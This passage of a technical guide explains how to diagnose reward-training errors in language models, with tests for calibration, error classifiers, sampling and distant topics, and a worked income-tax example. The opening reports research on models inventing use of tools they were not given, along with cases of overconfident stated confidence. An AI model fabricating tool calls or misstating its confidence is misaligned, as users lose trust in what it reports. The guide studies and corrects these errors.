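Inventions can rise without reward training, though a developer who saw only the first and third rows would probably blame it. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode changed no weights, but inventions with an irrelevant tool rose by 20 points. With no tool, they rose by only 4 requests out of 296, which could be chance. The distilled model, which had supervised training on another model's reasoning, also had a high rate, but that comparison is weaker because DeepSeek built it from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 instead of the Instruct version.

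Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied to reasoning more than to reward training in general. Their best evidence is the pair of reward-trained models, which differed only in whether they had to reason first. But the model that reasoned also learned its task much better, raising its average reward from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other reached only 0.28. A stronger tendency to call tools could explain part of the gap. Comparing the two models at equal reward would help settle this.

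Test 1 suggests a further cause. Every training task could be solved with the tools supplied, so a model lost no reward by always calling a tool. Training on grade-school mathematics also increased inventions, and those problems likewise included none that a model should decline.

The researchers then trained the model to prefer an honest refusal when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was present. The rate of invented tool use when no tool was available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the score on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate of invention only to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues describe the trade-off between reliability and ability as fundamental, but two remedies tried on one model are weak evidence for that, especially since neither added impossible tasks to the reward training itself.

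### Test 3: Fit a simple correction to the stated confidence

If the reward and the algorithm seem sound, the developer can measure how much of the error lies in the confidence numbers alone. The developer collects held-out answers, recording the stated confidence for each and whether it was right. On half of them, the developer fits a smooth curve that turns stated confidence into corrected confidence, then uses the other half to measure how much the curve lowers the Brier score.

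Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that this gain is closely tied to calibration error. Let v be the stated confidence, y the outcome (1 or 0) and h(v) the amount that a correction adds to v. The theorem allows only corrections in which h changes by no more than v does, so between confidences of 0.70 and 0.71 it can change by at most 0.01. It relates two quantities:

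post-processing gap = current Brier score − lowest Brier score that an allowed correction can reach

smooth calibration error = largest possible average of (y − v) × h(v), over allowed h with values from −1 to 1

The smooth calibration error does a similar job to ECE without sorting answers into bins. The theorem is

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

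The proof is short. A correction h lowers the Brier score by

2 × average of (y − v)h(v) − average of h(v)²

If ε is the smooth calibration error, the first term is at most 2ε. The second term can only reduce the gain, so the gain is at most 2ε. The lower limit comes from taking the h that attains the smooth calibration error and applying only a fraction ε of that correction. The first term is then 2ε² and the second is at most ε², so the gain is at least ε².

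The accuracy-trained model on HotpotQA is an example of the lower limit. It scored as if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, and it was right 63% of the time, so its smooth calibration error was 0.37. Changing that confidence to 63% lowers its Brier score by 0.137, which is 0.37².

The smooth calibration error can be as large as the square root of the gain from the best correction, so the error can be noticeable even when the gain is small. If the best correction improves the Brier score by 0.0004, the error is at most 0.02. A gain of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1, as when every confidence is 10 points too high. This limit applies to the best allowed correction, which a developer who tries one simple family of curves may not find.

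Minimizing a proper score doesn't guarantee a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a probability. The true probability is 0 for low inputs, 0.5 across a middle range and 1 for high inputs. The best-fitting curve rises steadily through the middle range, so it is too low on one side and too high on the other. It is miscalibrated even though no curve of that shape has a better log score.

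A large neural network can usually represent the correction by adding the equivalent of a few layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect, as a heuristic, that a well-trained network has already made such easy gains. This heuristic is also consistent with the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers. Those networks fitted small training sets so closely that their scores on the training images were a poor guide to their scores on new ones.

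Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extended the result to training on a finite dataset with a penalty of strength λ on complicated solutions. If the family of models can represent every allowed correction, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most

√(λ + remaining optimization error)

For new data of the same kind, the limit has two more terms, one for the complexity of the family and one for the size of the sample. The condition on the family is demanding. The paper shows that one common type of model meets it with a single input, as when someone fits a correction using confidence alone, but not with several inputs. Both papers also assume that training minimizes the score directly, so neither covers policy gradients.

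A large gain in this test means the model's general level of confidence is wrong. This error is among the easiest to fix, either by applying the correction to the model's output or by training longer on a scoring-rule reward. A small gain means the model is well calibrated, but the theorem does not apply to accuracy or AUROC. For example, a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have a gap of zero.

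Testing several topics together can also hide an error. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on two topics and is right 90% of the time on one and 30% on the other. Over equal numbers of questions, its overall accuracy is 60%, so no single correction helps. A separate correction for each topic would improve the Brier score by 0.09. The developer should therefore repeat the test within each topic.

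### Test 4: Train a classifier to spot wrong answers

A second network, trained as a classifier, can show whether a model's answers contain signs of error that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. The developer labels a large set of the model's answers as right or wrong and trains the classifier to predict the labels. The developer then compares the AUROC of the classifier with that of the stated confidence on new answers. If the classifier scores much higher, the answers contain signs of error that the model isn't using.

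Damani and colleagues found such a gap when they trained on mathematics. Each cell of the table shows the average over three mathematics datasets, followed by the average over five datasets on other subjects.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward, stated confidence | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Accuracy reward, simple probe | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.53 |
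| Accuracy reward, classifier | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.10 / 0.27 | 0.78 / 0.57 |
| RLCR | 72.7% / 50.9% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% / 43.8% | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.78 / 0.66 |

RLCR matched the classifier's ECE on mathematics but not its AUROC, so the reward had corrected the model's level of confidence without teaching it to use all the available signs of error. The model's written analyses of its own solutions were generic and seldom discussed particular steps.

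The researchers therefore added a short warm-up before the reward training. They took the untrained model's solutions to 500 problems, had DeepSeek-R1 check each solution step by step, and trained the model to imitate these checks. The examples contained no confidence scores. Training with RLCR's reward then produced an AUROC of 0.78, equal to the classifier's.

The reward was the same with and without the warm-up, so it was not the obstacle. The most likely explanation is that the model rarely produced a careful check on its own, so there was little good checking for the reward to reinforce. DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger model, so its examples may also have taught some new skill. But there were only 500 examples, and the classifier started from the same pretrained model without seeing any of them, which suggests that the pretrained model already had most of the ability.

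A high AUROC can be misleading, because the classifier may only have learned which topics are hard. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 algebra problems and 50 of 100 geometry problems. A classifier that knows only the topic has an AUROC of 0.74, although it can't tell a correct solution from a faulty one on the same topic. Damani and colleagues' AUROC for mathematics is an average of separate results for the three datasets, so differences between the datasets didn't inflate it, but differences between kinds of problem within each dataset could have. On other subjects, their classifier's AUROC fell to 0.57.

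The developer can check the first classifier by calculating its AUROC within each topic and by training a second classifier that is given the question but not the answer. If the second does as well as the first, both are predicting difficulty. A model could still use that information, since it is also given the question, but the improvement may not carry over to new topics.

A classifier that predicts errors poorly is weaker evidence than one that predicts them well. It may have had too few labelled answers, or the signs of error may be in the model's activations rather than its text. A classifier's score is also not an upper limit, since RLCR had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.66 for the classifier.

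### Test 5: Sample many times and look for a right answer

For each question the model gets wrong, the developer samples many answers, perhaps 256, and counts the correct ones. If correct answers are fairly common, reward training can make them more common. If they are very rare, training will seldom have one to reinforce. If none appears, the developer probably has to supply help, such as part of a solution or a source to search.

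A model that gets all 256 samples wrong may still have some chance of giving a right answer, though that chance is probably below about 3/256, or 1.2%, per sample. At 1.2%, a group of 8 samples would include a right answer about 9% of the time and a group of 32 about a third of the time, so larger groups might be enough.

A model can also get right answers by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 256 random guesses are practically certain to include the right one. Even on AIME problems, where the answer can be any of 1,000 numbers, they would include it 23% of the time. The developer should therefore read the reasoning behind a few of the right answers. Sampling the starting model also helps, because reward training can make some right answers disappear, as the dispute over pass@k showed.

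The same method works for confidence. If a model writes 95% in every sample, a scoring-rule reward has no lower number to reinforce. Damani and colleagues drew 16 complete responses to each question from their RLCR model, and its stated confidence varied noticeably more across those responses than across repeated analyses of one fixed answer. The accuracy-trained model stated 90–100% almost everywhere, so training that started from it would have had much less variation to select from.

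When some of a model's sampled answers are right, accurate confidence scores can sometimes help pick them out without more training. Suppose three of five samples give the same wrong answer, each with 20% confidence, and the other two give the right answer, each with 50%. A plain vote chooses the wrong answer, but a vote weighted by confidence favors the right one by 1.0 to 0.6. Damani and colleagues found that, on average over seven datasets, weighted votes were more accurate than both plain votes and choosing the single most confident response.

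### Test 6: Test on distant topics

The developer builds test sets that are increasingly different from the training questions and measures accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC on each. If the errors grow as the questions become less similar, the likely cause is narrow training data, and training with the same reward on a wider range of questions may fix them. If the errors are just as large on questions similar to the training set, something else is causing them.

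RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics was about twice as high after training on HotpotQA as after training on mathematics, although the test sets don't match exactly. AUROC falls when confidence stops separating right answers from wrong ones, and adjusting the general level of confidence can't repair that. When this happens on distant topics, the model may be falling back on the consistency of its answers, as Yax and colleagues found.

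Distant topics often also differ in difficulty, which makes the comparison misleading because a model that is always confident looks well calibrated wherever the questions are easy. One solution is to choose near and distant questions that another model gets right equally often. Choosing them by the tested model's own errors would distort the measurement of its calibration.

A fall in accuracy may not mean that a model has lost knowledge. After the supervised warm-up and training on mathematics, Damani and colleagues' model answered 43.8% of questions on other subjects correctly, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up. The researchers first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget things. When they read its responses, they saw that it often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding an instruction not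 to put numbers there when the question had nothing to do with mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a habit the model had picked up by training on problems with numerical answers.

The most convincing version of this test adds some of the distant topics to the training and holds out others. Better calibration on the held-out topics shows that wider training helps in general. If calibration improves only on the added topics, the model has mostly learned how often it is right on each of them.

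### Test 7: Raise the stakes

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested the common assumption that biases would disappear if mistakes cost more. They studied 1,236 university students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn some students a bonus of about $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical month's income for them. Students offered the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each question.

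The table shows the share of right answers with the small bonus, the change with the large one, and the largest improvement that the study's 95% confidence intervals allow.

| Task | Right with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
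| Base rates, given as counts of people | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Testing a rule about abstract cards | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Testing a rule about drinking age | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. In one of those questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but a quick check shows that it costs 5. A sixth task measured anchoring, and irrelevant numbers shifted estimates about as much with the large bonus as with the small one.

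Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people overrule a hasty answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. The results for the more intuitive versions of the tasks are less certain and don't rule out sizeable gains. But no bias came close to disappearing. The researchers quote Camerer and Hogarth, who concluded in an earlier survey that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives."

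For a model, raising the stakes can't simply mean multiplying the reward by 100. If the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards, the factor cancels out. Otherwise it mainly acts like a larger step size. In both cases the same behavior still earns the most. (If training also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a larger reward does weaken that penalty by comparison.)

A developer can instead make one error count more relative to everything else, either by penalizing it more harshly or by adding training questions that expose it. Studies of people also distinguish the severity of a penalty from incentives in general. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) ran five experiments on how people learn a repeated decision, studying how harshly the task penalized departures from the best choice together with the effects of incentives.

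Experiments on models have had mixed results. Whitehouse and colleagues' stricter reward made a judge's verdicts depend less on the order of the responses. But the models Kalai and colleagues tested still answered too often under harsh stated penalties. When Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, giving up became the best policy on hard questions. Any change to a penalty therefore requires repeating test 1.

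If a higher penalty reduces the error, the original incentive was too weak. But a higher penalty can also make a model more cautious without making it any better at recognizing its errors. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 630 right. After the penalty rises, it answers only 600. If 420 of those are right, its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 70%, and it has withheld right and wrong answers at the same rate. If 540 are right, its accuracy has risen to 90%, and it has learned to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong.

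### From results to remedies

More than one row of the table may apply to the same model.

| Result | Likely source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The error earns at least as much as the intended behavior | Reward or grader | Change the reward or repair the grader |
| The error shrinks under another algorithm with the same reward | Training algorithm | Keep the new algorithm |
| A smooth correction removes most of the calibration error | General level of confidence | Apply the correction, or train longer on a scoring-rule reward |
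| A classifier beats the stated confidence, even within topics | Information the model doesn't use | Train on examples of careful checking, then use the same reward |
| Neither a classifier nor a probe of the activations finds signs of error | Possibly no usable information | Add search, tools or a second model |
| Right answers appear, but rarely | Too little to reinforce | Draw more samples, or start with easier versions |
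| No right answer appears | Missing fact or method | Supply sources, partial solutions or full solutions |
| Errors are small near the training questions and large far away | Narrow training data | Train on more varied topics |
| The error shrinks when it costs more or comes up more often | Weak incentive | Keep the higher cost or the added questions |

Suppose a company trains a model on questions about income tax with RLCR's reward. The model gets 700 of 1,000 new questions right. It states 97% confidence in 500 answers, of which 400 are right, and 87% in the other 500, of which 300 are right. Its ECE is 0.22.

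The reward passes test 1, and a hand check of 200 grades finds only one mistake. Test 2 shows that the algorithm is at fault because it divides by the spread of rewards. Without the division, the model is just as accurate but states 92% and 72% for the same two groups, and ECE falls to 0.12. Repeated runs differ by at most 0.01.

In test 3, subtracting 12 points from every confidence lowers the Brier score from 0.214 to 0.200 and removes the remaining calibration error. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the subtraction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

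A classifier trained on the model's other answers predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and averages 0.77 within single topics such as pensions. A classifier given only the questions reaches 0.64, so the solutions contain signs of error that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. The company trains the model on 500 examples of step-by-step checking and repeats the reward training, which raises the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.76.

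Next, the company samples 256 answers to each of the 300 questions that the model got wrong. On 190 questions, at least 5% of the samples are right and soundly reasoned, so a group of 8 samples has at least a 34% chance of including one such answer, and further reward training should help. On 40 questions, such answers are rarer, and the company adds easier versions of those problems. On the other 70, it finds none. Most of these depend on rules that changed after pretraining, so the company gives the model a search tool.

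The model answers half of the questions on employment law correctly, but its average confidence on them is 70%. Its training didn't cover employment law. Adding questions on property and family law to the training narrows this 20-point gap to 9 points, even though employment law is still not included.

The model also tends to overlook exemptions. When a question mentions an exemption that cancels the usual rule, the model still applies the rule half the time. Only 1% of the training questions contain such an exemption, so the model loses very little reward through this habit. The company raises the share to 10% without changing the reward formula, so the habit now loses the model ten times as much reward. The model then overlooks the exemption in 12% of new cases instead of 50%.
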